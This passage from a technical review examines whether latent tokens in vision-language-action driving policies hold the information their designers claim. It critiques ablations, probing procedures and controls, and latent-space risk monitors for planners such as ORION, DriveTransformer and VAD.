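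The same caution applies to decoded text. The language decoder's text ended in exactly the right driving decision in 71.0 per cent of 500 NAVSIM test scenes. A model that wrote out its reasoning scored 73.2 per cent, and an earlier latent method with a text decoder scored 67.2. *OneVL* treats this as a sign that the explanations are faithful, but the score measures agreement with the reference text. The comparison also lacks a decoder that receives only the image and route command, so we can't tell how much of the 71.0 per cent score depends on the latent tokens.

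Shang and colleagues have better evidence that their codes carry information. They combined codes from one scene with the current image from another and decoded the result. The ego codes transferred the ego vehicle's motion, and the environment codes changed how the surrounding vehicles moved. The current image stayed the same, so what the decoder would generate from that image alone can't explain the change. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the codes came from real pairs of frames. On the road, the policy has to predict the codes and can get them wrong.

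Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the planner uses the same information, because the decoder and the planner can depend on different parts of a token. In one of DynVLA's failures, the policy predicted codes that wrongly showed the car in front moving forward, and it planned to follow the car straight ahead. The wrong codes may have caused the wrong plan, but the policy could also have misjudged the car in the image and made both errors as a result.

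LCDrive's proposals need no decoder, but they raise the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues measured the average distance from the final trajectory to the nearer of the two proposals, in a version of the model that received the true positions of other road users. It was 0.614 metres, and they conclude that the policy actively uses its proposals. But the two proposals were only 0.412 metres apart, so the final trajectory was further from its nearest proposal than the proposals were from each other. Two plans that one model makes for the same scene will usually be similar anyway, so we'd expect a small distance whether the policy used its proposals or ignored them and planned again from the images.

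One variant of *OneVL* adds a small network that receives only the hidden state of the last latent token and outputs the whole trajectory at once. It scored 86.83, against 87.47 for a model that writes its trajectory directly without latent tokens. That state therefore holds enough information for reasonably good driving. It may not hold future motion or written reasoning, because the token comes after the image and the route command and can collect information from either.

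### What the ablations found

The main PDM scores are below. Luo and colleagues report scores after reinforcement learning, and the other studies report them before it, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

| Study | Version | PDM score |
|---|---|---|
| *OneVL* | No latent tokens | 87.47 |
| | Without the visual decoder | 87.97 |
| | Without the language decoder | 88.53 |
| | Full model | 88.84 |
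| Luo and colleagues | No reasoning | 86.0 |
| | Written reasoning | 87.2 |
| | Latent tokens without supervision | 89.8 |
| | Latent tokens with supervision | 91.3 |
| Shang and colleagues | No codes | 85.6 |
| | Codes that mix ego and other motion | 85.8 |
| | Separate codes | 87.2 |

In *OneVL*, predicting future images adds 0.87 points, compared with 0.31 for predicting written reasoning. The full model outperforms written reasoning on NAVSIM and also on three other datasets, where its displacement errors are lower. For example, its error on ROADWork, a dataset of construction zones, is 12.49 pixels, compared with 13.18 for written reasoning. But none of the ablated versions keeps the latent tokens and drops both decoders, so we don't know how much the tokens would help without any training target.

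The score fell much further, to 67.13, when the designers trained all the parts together from the start. The training gradients were over a thousand times larger than in the staged version, and the decoded "future" frames were unrelated to the input. This shows that the order of training matters, but it gives little evidence about what the tokens hold in a model that trained properly.

Luo and colleagues tested latent tokens trained without any geometry or motion target, a comparison that *OneVL* lacks. These tokens raised the score from 86.0 to 89.8, and adding both targets raised it to 91.3. Over 70 per cent of the total gain therefore came without the supervision that the tokens are named after, although the score fluctuated more during reinforcement learning without it. The two targets also seem largely interchangeable, since motion alone gave 90.9 and geometry alone 91.0.

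The results table in *LaST-VLA* shows that the first-phase mask raised the score by 0.9 points, from 90.4 to 91.3, though the text puts the gain at 2.0. Changing the number of tokens made less difference. Other versions, with 30 to 84 tokens, scored 90.8 or 90.9, just below the chosen design with 48. If the planner needed every token for a separate piece of geometry or motion, we might expect a larger drop when Luo and colleagues halved one of the token groups.

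DynVLA is more sensitive to its design. It scored 86.5 when predicting one second of codes, 87.2 with two seconds and 86.6 with four. With eight codes per step, it scored 86.4 when six were for the ego vehicle and two for the environment, and 86.9 when the split was reversed. This is modest evidence that the environment codes contribute something beyond a draft of the plan. The benefit of the codes also grew with reinforcement learning, from 1.6 points to 3.0.

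Tan and colleagues report that LCDrive's displacement error over 6.4 seconds was 1.762 metres without reasoning, 1.668 with latent tokens and 1.626 after reinforcement learning. The share of plans that collided within five seconds fell from 2.2 to 1.6 and then 0.8 per cent. They argue that reinforcement learning helps only a model that reasons, because it didn't improve a version that received the true recent positions of other road users but had no reasoning steps. They don't report results for reinforcement learning on the ordinary version without reasoning, so the drop in error from 1.762 to 1.626 metres combines the effects of adding latent tokens and reinforcement learning.

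In Tan and colleagues' own table, LCDrive had a higher error than a policy with written reasoning in 9 of 15 types of scenario, although they state that its error was lower in every type. The 9 include following a lead vehicle (1.708 metres against 1.455) and reacting to a car that cuts in (2.385 against 1.884), where predictions of other vehicles' motion should help most. The comparison is unfair to LCDrive because the other policy was trained on over 100 times as much data. Still, the results don't support the idea that tokens trained on traffic motion help most in traffic.

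### Why retraining doesn't isolate content

When designers retrain a policy without its latent tokens, they remove more than the tokens' content. The new model has fewer positions at which to compute, so it does less computation before it plans. It also trains with different gradients, which determine how each part of the network changes. In *OneVL*, the decoders' errors alter the whole main model in the last stage. Learning to predict future images could improve how the model processes the current image, and the planner could benefit through the bypass path without using the latent tokens.

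The missing control is a model with content-free tokens, equal in number to the real ones. The designer would put the same fixed vectors at those positions in every scene and at every layer, so that they could carry nothing about the road, and train the model for just as long. In a fuller set of comparisons, another version would keep the training targets but hide the tokens from the planner:

| Version | Tokens hold scene information | Training target for tokens | Planner receives tokens |
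|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free tokens | no | no | yes |
| Unsupervised tokens | yes | no | yes |
| Supervised but hidden tokens | yes | yes | no |
| Full model | yes | yes | yes |

If content-free tokens did as well as the full model, the tokens' content would not explain the gain. If the hidden tokens did as well, the target would be helping by improving the rest of the network. The difference between the unsupervised version and the full model measures what the target adds, whether through the tokens' content or the rest of the network. In Luo and colleagues' study, that difference was 1.5 points, and the unsupervised tokens could hold any scene information that improved the plan.

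Some existing results come close to these controls. DynVLA's mixed codes carry almost no information because their codebook collapsed, and they improved the score by only 0.2 points. If that version generated as many codes as the full one, extra computation explains little of DynVLA's gain. This result may not apply to LaST-VLA, whose continuous vectors can hold useful information without a codebook or a target.

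Luo and colleagues also changed the target while keeping the form of the loss. The policy scored 91.0 when they matched the geometry tokens to the last layer of VGGT, and 90.3 or 90.4 when they matched them to early layers, which they think mostly encode visual texture. Adding an extra loss can't by itself explain this difference of about 0.6 points. But a better target could still work by improving the image features.

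LCDrive provides the clearest evidence that a planner can use such content. When its world-model tokens held the true positions of other road users, including their future positions, the error before reinforcement learning was 1.268 metres, against 1.668 with predicted tokens. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so the difference came from the accuracy of the content. However, the true positions included information that the planner could not get from its cameras. Predicted tokens come from images the planner already receives, so it may gain much less from them. Testing whether it uses them would require changing the predicted tokens in a single trained model while holding its weights and inputs fixed.

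## Probing a token for intention: procedure and controls

A probe requires only the frozen model and some recorded scenes, so it is a simple way to test whether a token holds the information its designers claim. But a probe can easily reach high accuracy for other reasons, and most of the procedure is designed to rule them out.

### Choosing a label and fitting the probe

To test whether a token encodes the ego vehicle's intended manoeuvre, the experimenter could label each scene with the route command, the model's planned trajectory, a sentence the model generates about its plan, or what the recorded driver did next. These labels can disagree badly. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) found that the written decisions of MindDrive, a VLA driving policy, contradict its own planned trajectories on the vast majority of frames. A probe trained on the written decisions would therefore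 test a different claim from one trained on the trajectories. For their own policy, Zhang and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that assigns one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) based on the next three seconds of the recorded trajectory. A rule like this also produces good probe labels, because anyone who applies it gets the same answer.

The experimenter then records the hidden state at a stated position and layer, and assigns whole routes to either the training or the test data. Consecutive frames of a drive have nearly identical images and labels. If they are split between training and test data, the probe can do well just by recognising the street.

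The usual linear probe for several classes is multinomial logistic regression:

P(k | h) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

Here h is the hidden state, and w_k and b_k are the weights and offset that the probe learns for class k. Each class gets a score, w_k · h + b_k, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities. If "turn right" scores 3, "go straight" scores 1 and four other manoeuvres score 0, the probability of a right turn is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 4), or 0.75. Training minimises

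−Σ_i c(y_i) × log P(y_i | h_i) + λ × Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

where y_i is the true class of scene i and c(y_i) is a weight for that class. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large probe weights. It matters because a hidden state can contain thousands of numbers. With fewer training scenes than numbers, a linear probe can usually fit any labels at all, including random ones. The experimenter should choose λ, and compute any rescaling of the hidden states, from the training routes only.

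If 70 per cent of frames show a car following its lane, a probe that always predicts "follow the lane" is right 70 per cent of the time. The class weights discourage this in training by making errors on rare manoeuvres count more. In testing, the experimenter can average the accuracy over the classes, so that with six classes a probe that always predicts the same class scores 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

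### Ruling out easier explanations

A baseline probe trained only on the ego state and recent path shows how well intention can be predicted without the token. For a model that also plans from the route command, such as *VITAL* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the baseline should include the command too. Tang, Feng and colleagues traced end-to-end planners' over-reliance on ego status to designs that mix it into the bird's-eye-view encoder early on. In such a planner, much of what looks like scene understanding in a later token may come from the car's own motion.

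Another useful baseline is a probe on the visual tokens as they enter the language model. If it predicts the manoeuvre as well as the latent-token probe does, the information was already in the visual tokens before the language model processed them.

Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network also tests whether its accuracy depends on training. Attention mixes visual tokens into later positions even when its weights are random, so a probe on the untrained copy may do well too. For a VLA driving policy, the most informative version would keep the trained vision encoder and randomise only the language model, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the language model's training.

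The remaining worry is that the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They were probing the language model ELMo for parts of speech. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No language model has a reason to encode these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

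| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer improved selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, randomly disables units during training and did not improve selectivity consistently. Linear probes are therefore the sensible default, though they miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

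In driving, the nearest counterpart to a word is a route, so the experimenter can assign each route a random manoeuvre and use it to label all of that route's frames. A probe can score highly on these labels by recognising routes that appear in both the training and test data. It should score no better than chance if the two sets share no routes, so this control mainly checks whether the data were split properly. To measure how much a probe can memorise when the routes are kept separate, the experimenter has to assign the random labels to something that recurs across routes, such as each combination of town and weather.

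*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a finer control for probes on language models. The probes predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would succeed in a transplant experiment, and states from early in the chain succeeded more often. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. An experimenter studying a driving model could likewise shuffle the real labels among the frames of each route. A probe that only recognises routes would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

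*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels can produce a trivial task unlike language, for which the best model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity ranked the probes wrongly. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although other experiments suggested that it was the most selective probe in the study. This can happen because a representation can help with a random task. A word's random tag depends only on which word it is, which a language model encodes. In driving, a token that clearly encodes the weather would likewise raise any probe's score on random weather labels.

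*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs more bits, even if it is just as accurate. This measure needs less tuning than selectivity, but it doesn't show whether the token merely repeats an input, so the baselines are still necessary.

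### An invented example

Suppose a researcher probes a token for six manoeuvres, using 2,000 test frames from 50 routes that are not in the training data. The test set has equal numbers of each manoeuvre. All the figures are invented.

| The probe receives | It predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Manoeuvre | 17% |
| Ego state and recent path | Manoeuvre | 91% |
| Token | Manoeuvre | 95% |
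| Token, ego state and recent path | Manoeuvre | 95% |
| Token | Random label for each town and weather | 40% |

A probe on the token is 95 per cent accurate, against 17 per cent by chance. Of that 78-point difference, 74 points are available from the car's own motion, because a car that has started to turn right will usually keep turning right. The token adds the other 4 points to what the policy already received.

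Selectivity is 95 − 40 = 55 points, which is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That may well be true here, but the token could still have copied the property from the ego state.

A gain of 4 points may still be important. Suppose one frame in ten comes before the driver has changed speed or direction. If a probe on the inputs is 40 per cent accurate on those frames and a probe on the token is 80 per cent accurate, that difference accounts for the whole gain. A researcher interested in intention should report these early frames separately, because the driver has not yet begun the intended manoeuvre.

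The uncertainty also depends on whether the analysis treats frames or routes as independent. Suppose adding the token corrects the baseline's answer on 8 per cent of frames and makes a correct answer wrong on 4 per cent, a net gain of 4 points. If the 2,000 frames were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain would be about 2.5 to 5.5 points. But frames from one route tend to be right or wrong together. If the gain varies across the 50 routes with a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error is 15 / √50 = 2.1 points. The interval is then about −0.2 to 8.2 points, so the researcher can't rule out that the token adds nothing.

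### The study of ORION's planning token

The VLA driving policy ORION is a good subject for probing because its planner reads only one token, the planning token. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (Babu, Coors and colleagues, 2026) examines this token in one released version of the model. ORION's language model has 32 layers, so the token has 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, one before the first layer and one after each layer.

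The label was the route command, which has six values in Bench2Drive. Babu and colleagues took 2,000 validation frames, 400 from each of five situations: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs. They cleared the model's memory of earlier frames before processing each new frame. At every layer, they fitted a regularised logistic regression with balanced class weights and tested it with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the frames in turn.

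Probe accuracy rose from 16.7 per cent before the first layer to 97.7 per cent after it, then stayed high through the remaining layers, peaking at 98.6 per cent. Babu and colleagues conclude that "semantic intent" is linearly decodable in early layers. They also stress that the text prompt never contains the command.

### Using the planner as a lens

The same study asked when the token becomes usable for planning, with a method adapted from the logit lens. In a language model, the logit lens applies the final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to find which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Babu and colleagues applied ORION's planner in the same way to the token h_ℓ after each layer ℓ:

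trajectory(ℓ) = planner(normalise(h_ℓ))

The researchers apply the same normalisation that the token goes through in ordinary driving and keep the planner frozen. The planner generates a three-second trajectory for each of the six commands, and the researchers measure the average distance between the trajectory for the true command and the recorded one. ORION's planner nominally samples from a distribution, but in this version of the model eight different samples moved the trajectory by less than a millimetre, so chance hardly affects the result.

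The planner's average error fell from 6.23 metres before the first layer to 2.11 metres after the last. Half of that improvement had occurred by layer 15, or layer 17 for giving way, but the error rose again around layers 29 to 31 before reaching its minimum at the final layer. A test on 5,291 consecutive frames with the memory left intact showed the same pattern. After the first layer, the probe could already identify the command with 97.7 per cent accuracy, but the planner's error was higher than before that layer.

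That could mean that the first-layer token lacked information for planning, or that it held the information in a format the planner couldn't use. The planner had only ever trained on final-layer tokens. To find out, Babu and colleagues trained small networks to convert first-layer states into something that resembled the final token, using 3,536 separate training scenes:

| What the frozen planner received | Average error |
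|---|---|
| First-layer planning token, unconverted | 8.51 m |
| First-layer planning token, converted | 3.47 m |
| All first-layer tokens, converted by a larger network | 2.98 m |
| Final-layer planning token | 2.17 m |

Converting the planning token alone closes 79 per cent of the gap between the first and last layers, and converting the whole sequence closes 87 per cent. The lens therefore measures compatibility with the planner, as Babu and colleagues say, and can't show when planning information first appears.

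The larger converter has about 40 million parameters and receives all 599 tokens, including 529 vision tokens, so it may do much of the planning itself. In *Orion-Lite*, Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026) replaced ORION's language model with a six-layer network that reads the same perception tokens directly. They trained the network to imitate ORION's planning tokens and the recorded trajectories, and the driving score rose from 77.7 to 80.6. Even without imitating ORION's planning tokens, the network scored 73.9 in one comparison and 77.4 in another. The tokens entering ORION's language model must therefore already hold most of what this benchmark requires, so a good readout after one layer is unsurprising. Babu and colleagues could have checked this by training their converter on the tokens before the first layer.

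Masking tokens shows which ones the larger converter depends on. With only the vision tokens, its error was 3.13 metres, close to the 2.98 metres it reached with all tokens. With only the planning token, the error rose to 5.92 metres. This test understates what the planning token holds, because the larger converter had never learned to work without the other tokens. The smaller converter, which trained on the planning token alone, reached an error of 3.47 metres.

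A pruning experiment gives another reason not to assume that a layer with a bad readout is useless. When Babu and colleagues removed layers starting with those that decoded worst through the planner, the error rose by 27 per cent at the first removal. When they instead removed the eight layers that least changed the planning token's direction, the error rose by about 5 per cent, from 2.06 to 2.17 metres, and the language model ran 1.33 times as fast. Some layers that decode badly evidently prepare information for later ones. All these results are open-loop, so they don't show how the shortened model would drive.

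### Where the command could come from

Before the first layer, the planning token has received nothing from any other position. It is the same vector in every frame, so no probe could do better than a constant answer. The jump from 16.7 to 97.7 per cent shows that the token has received information about the scene by the end of that layer. Any layer that passed on its inputs would produce such a jump, so it is not evidence that the first layer works out where the car should go.

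A standard of 16.7 per cent is also low for these frames, because Babu and colleagues balanced them by situation but not by command. About 99 per cent of the overtaking frames share one command, and those 396 frames alone are 19.8 per cent of the total. The command also hardly varies, or is very unevenly distributed, in the braking and giving-way frames. If the same command dominates all three groups, always guessing it could be right on more than half of the 2,000 frames. Unless the reported accuracy is an average over commands, it should be compared with the accuracy of that constant guess. But an uneven mix of commands can't explain the whole result, because the probe also reaches 95 to 98 per cent after the first layer on the merging and traffic-sign frames, where the commands vary and the test is harder.

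A more serious problem is that Babu and colleagues split the frames at random without keeping routes together. Their validation data has 12,806 frames, the same total that Zhang and colleagues give for Bench2Drive's 50 validation clips, so the 2,000 frames come from at most 50 short drives. An average clip has 256 frames over roughly 150 metres, which puts consecutive frames about 60 centimetres apart. For giving way, the researchers used 400 of the 470 available frames, and 470 is fewer than two average clips contain. Almost every test frame would have had close neighbours in the training folds. With 4,096 numbers per frame, the probe could have learned to recognise the drive and recall its command. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that route correlations may have helped the probe, and that they rescaled the data before splitting it. They didn't run a control that assigned each route a random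 command, which would have shown how much the probe could gain by recognising drives.

Even with a perfect split, the planning token might be copying the command from an input. Babu and colleagues write that the model can't copy the command from text and must generate any signal about it internally. But according to Gu and colleagues, the tokens that enter ORION's language model include the ego state and the driving command, as vectors alongside the visual features. Both descriptions can be true if the command enters only as a vector, but then the planning token could still copy it. Fu and colleagues use 512 scene queries and 16 history queries, which makes 528, while Babu and colleagues count 529 vision tokens. The extra token may hold the ego state and command, though neither study identifies it.

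Even if the command is not an input, we should expect information about it in the hidden states of a model trained like ORION. The training included questions about the car's behaviour, and Fu and colleagues had the automatic annotator use the same six commands in the answers, such as "lane follow" or "change lane left". The command also affects the training loss for the trajectories.

After one layer of the language model, the planning token can only have collected what other positions held on entry and done a small amount of computation on it. If a linear probe can read the command at that point, the perception tokens probably already carried it in a fairly simple form. The 97.7 per cent result is therefore better evidence about ORION's perception stage than about reasoning in its language model. A probe on the 529 vision tokens would test this directly. If there is a command vector, an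 experimenter could also change it while keeping the images fixed and check whether the probe's output changes.

The planner also may not need this information from the token. In Babu and colleagues' evaluation, the true command selects one of the six trajectories after the planner has produced them all, so it can determine the car's path without going through the token. The token needs enough information for a good left-turn trajectory and a good right-turn one, but it doesn't have to indicate which the car should follow. The study supports only the claim that a linear probe can decode the command from the planning token of one version of ORION, on drives already sampled to train the probe. It gives little evidence that the token encodes an intention the model formed.

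### When a probe fails

If a probe for "the pedestrian will step into the road" scores no better than its baseline, the token may not hold that information. The probe may also have had too few examples, or a linear probe may have missed a nonlinear code. The information could be in another token or layer, or too many of the labels could be wrong. ORION's first-layer token is an example of a failed readout, since the frozen planner could make little use of it until a small converter changed its format.

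A failed probe is more informative if experimenters also run the same probe, with a similar number of examples, on something they know the token encodes. If the probe can recover the ego vehicle's speed but not the pedestrian's next move, the failure is less likely to come from a broken procedure. Experimenters should also check that the label varies. In the overtaking frames, a probe that always predicted the most common command would score about 99 per cent, so a high score or a failure to improve on the baseline is weak evidence about what the token encodes.

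How to interpret a probe that finds nothing also depends on the model's structure. ORION's planner gets scene information only through the planning token, so if removing a pedestrian from the images changes the candidate trajectories, the token must hold some information about that change, and the probe has missed it. In a policy with a bypass path, the change could affect the trajectories without passing through the token, so the token may hold no information about it.

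## Probing for risk before a collision

Risk is harder to label than the route command, which is known for every frame, because a recording shows only one outcome and not how likely a collision was. If a child at the kerb would run into the road in 1 of 20 repeats of the same scene, the recording will usually show the car passing without incident, and a label based on the outcome will be "safe". Collisions are also rare, so a probe has few positive examples to learn from. Risk is correlated with speed, braking and the type of scene, so a probe can predict many collisions without any information about what the car will hit.

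### Where risk labels come from

One source of risk labels is the model's own later failures. The researcher lets the policy drive in a simulator, records every failure, and labels a frame 1 if a failure follows within a window of, say, two seconds, and 0 otherwise. This method needs no human judgement, but it counts a near miss as safe, and the label jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the window even if the scene barely changes. The choice of training frames also affects how well the probe detects failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which studied VLA models for robot manipulation, not driving, found that training a probe on the segment before each failure improved early detection by up to 30 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

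Simulated near-collisions let a researcher study risk without training a risk probe. The researcher instead trains a probe to predict something with an exact label, such as where other vehicles will be, and examines its output in the last seconds before a crash.

A vision-language model can also judge hazards that don't end in a collision, such as failing to stop for a school bus. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had such a model judge every tenth frame of simulated drives, then copied each answer to the next nine frames. The model received four camera views, the ego state, its previous judgement, and the car's movement since then. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the latent state of a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The world model isn't a driving policy, so the results don't show what any planner's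 tokens hold.

In scenes with emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses, the classifier was right on 89.5 per cent of frames, compared with 94.1 per cent for a vision-language model that judged every frame. The classifier took about 9 milliseconds per frame, and the vision-language model took 2.9 seconds. About 62 per cent of these frames were unsafe, far more than in ordinary driving. In 30 minutes of ordinary driving, the classifier raised false alarms on 8.3 per cent of frames, which fell to 1.0 per cent, or about 18 seconds in total, after Cheng and colleagues added a filter against small fluctuations.

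On average, the classifier also warned of school-bus hazards 2.8 seconds before their annotated start. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the world model's ability to predict. But they define the start as the moment the bus activates its stop sign, and 72 per cent of frames in the main set of school-bus clips were unsafe, so the classifier could warn early just by recognising the type of clip. In one example, its safety score began to fall as the ego vehicle started a right turn, but the annotated danger began only when the turn ended, so the score may have been responding to the turn rather than the bus.

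In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), human experts marked when a warning sign first appeared in each of 523 driving scenarios, when the hazard became visible, and when the collision or near-collision occurred. The median gap between the warning sign and the visible hazard was 1.63 seconds. A probe that succeeds during that gap anticipates the hazard, while one that succeeds only afterwards may just detect it. But the experts chose scenarios that led to a hazard. As Liu and colleagues point out, a leading car may brake for a hidden obstacle, a traffic signal or ordinary traffic, so a fair test also needs clips in which the braking has a harmless cause.

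### The Structured Representation Probe

*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses each policy's own failures as labels. It studies DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, three planners without a language model that keep separate tokens for other road users (called actors), the ego vehicle and the map. The study recorded each policy's tokens as it drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes, along with any collisions, red-light or stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. Of these routes, 132 were used for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing, which avoids the ORION study's problem with neighbouring frames.

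The Structured Representation Probe learns a separate risk direction, w, for each of the three groups. It gives every token a score and then pools the scores:

ℓ_n = w_group · x_n + b_group

g = τ × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓ_n / τ)]

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Here x_n is a token after normalisation, b is an offset, N is the number of tokens and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose nine tokens score −3 and one, for a car about to pull out, scores +3. A plain average would be −2.4, giving a risk of 0.08. The formula gives g = 0.72 and a risk of 0.67, so the one dangerous car still has a large effect on the result. Dividing by N prevents the risk from rising just because there are more tokens.

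During training, extra outputs also predict the type of failure. This raised the ROC-AUC for DriveTransformer from 0.793 to 0.833. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random frame from before a failure scores higher than a random frame from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. The main results for DriveTransformer, with a two-second window, are below:

| Monitor | ROC-AUC | Event recall | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
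| Structured Representation Probe | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.701 s |
| Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.633 s |
| Task-aware risk | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.532 s |
| Task-relevant failure detection | 0.496 | 0.320 | 0.337 s |

Temporal consistency measures how much the policy's recent plans and controls have changed. The other two monitors estimate how alternative traffic situations would affect the plan. Event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the preceding two seconds, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 5 per cent of frames. Lead time counts a missed failure as zero seconds. For the failures each method caught, warnings came on average about 1.41 seconds ahead with the probe and 1.25 seconds with temporal consistency.

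For DriveTransformer, the probe therefore ranks frames much better than temporal consistency does but catches no more failures. It flagged 30.0 per cent of the frames that preceded a failure, against 14.5 per cent for temporal consistency, so most of its advantage comes from raising more alarms for about the same number of failures. If about 8 per cent of frames precede a failure, as the precision of the near-chance monitor suggests, only around a third of the frames the probe flagged would precede one.

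The probe also ranked frames better than temporal consistency did for the other two planners, with a ROC-AUC of 0.868 against 0.751 for UniAD and 0.853 against 0.810 for VAD. For UniAD it caught more failures too, with an event recall of 0.725 against 0.573, but for VAD the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.713 and 0.723. On a new set of 220 routes, the same probes scored between 0.807 and 0.923, so they had not just memorised the original routes. The researchers chose the table's thresholds using the test frames, but they also tried the thresholds saved from validation. With those, DriveTransformer's probe caught 72 per cent of failures on the new routes, with a false-alarm rate of 6.4 per cent.

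### A dangerous scene or a policy about to fail

A high probe score could mean that the scene is dangerous for any driver, or that this policy is about to make a mistake. The labels come from the policy's own failures, so the probe can succeed by detecting either.

Some of the evidence suggests that the probes' predictions depend on the policy. When Liang and colleagues removed the ego tokens from the trained DriveTransformer probe, event recall on the new routes fell from 0.681 to 0.411, while removing the actor tokens lowered it only to 0.631. A probe trained on ego tokens alone had an event recall of 0.495, close to the full probe's 0.497 on the original test routes. The extra outputs also predicted rule violations with a ROC-AUC of 0.815 to 0.852 across the three planners. Predicting that a car will run a red light depends at least partly on what the policy is about to do, because a red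 light isn't dangerous in itself.

But DriveTransformer's actor, map and planning tokens exchange information at every stage, so its ego tokens could hold information about an oncoming lorry. A probe trained only on actor tokens had a slightly higher ROC-AUC than one trained on ego tokens, 0.812 against 0.795. The researchers acknowledge that they would need interventions to establish a cause.

The study also lacks a comparison with a classifier trained on the ego state, route command and planned trajectory. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) makes that comparison for VAD on recorded nuScenes scenes. A probe on VAD's 512-number planning vector predicted when the plan would average more than 2 metres from the recorded path, with a ROC-AUC of 0.868. A classifier given only 24 numbers describing the ego state, command and planned trajectory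 reached 0.924. Adding the planning vector to those 24 numbers gave no statistically clear improvement.

This comparison is partly circular, because the error is computed from the planned trajectory. However, Advani and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted how close the plan would come to other road users or whether it would touch the road boundary, and the 24 numbers don't include the positions of either. Their test was open-loop, so it doesn't overturn the Bench2Drive results. But it means that without this baseline, a ROC-AUC of 0.833 can't show that the tokens hold information about risk beyond the car's motion and plan.

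An experimenter could separate danger from impending failure by starting two policies from the same simulator state and running each one many times while varying the other traffic. Suppose policy A fails in 40 per cent of runs from one state and policy B in 2 per cent, while from another state A fails in 2 per cent and B in 40 per cent. Averaged over the two policies, the states are equally dangerous. A probe on A's tokens should score the states about the same if it tracks danger in the scene, but should score the first much higher if it tracks A's own weaknesses. The existing recordings don't allow this frame-by-frame comparison, because policies that drive the same route soon reach different positions.

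Some evidence from outside driving suggests that the two can differ. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that follow written directions, comparing signals from the agents' outputs with depth measurements of their surroundings. Where the agent hadn't already stalled, depth predicted collisions with a ROC-AUC of 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the output signals. The study didn't examine latent tokens, but it suggests that a risk monitor also needs a baseline built from scene geometry.

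### Predicting where other vehicles will go

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three models for the future positions of other vehicles: a transformer trained by behaviour cloning, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an imitation-trained model that predicts the trajectories of several vehicles. None of them is a VLA driving policy. They receive vehicle states and road features as numbers instead of camera images, so the study does not cover how models recognise vehicles.

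The researchers divided the 100 by 100 metres around the ego vehicle into an 8 by 8 grid. A linear probe predicted which of the 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, another vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later. They trained the same kind of probe on the model's raw inputs and subtracted its score. The measure was macro F1, which combines missed cases and false positives for each square and then averages over the squares. The gains over the raw inputs, in percentage points, were:

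| Model | Training scenes | 1 s ahead | 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 5.6 | −0.8 |

So the models hold some information about other vehicles in a more usable form than their inputs do, but mostly about the next second. SMART kept its advantage better at longer horizons. The behaviour-cloning probe's total score never reached 10 per cent, while a probe for the ego vehicle's own future position scored over 50 per cent. The behaviour-cloning score is low partly because the measure gives rarely occupied squares as much weight as common ones. More training data also made the models favour vehicles that would soon be close, but they didn't clearly favour approaching vehicles over those moving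 away.

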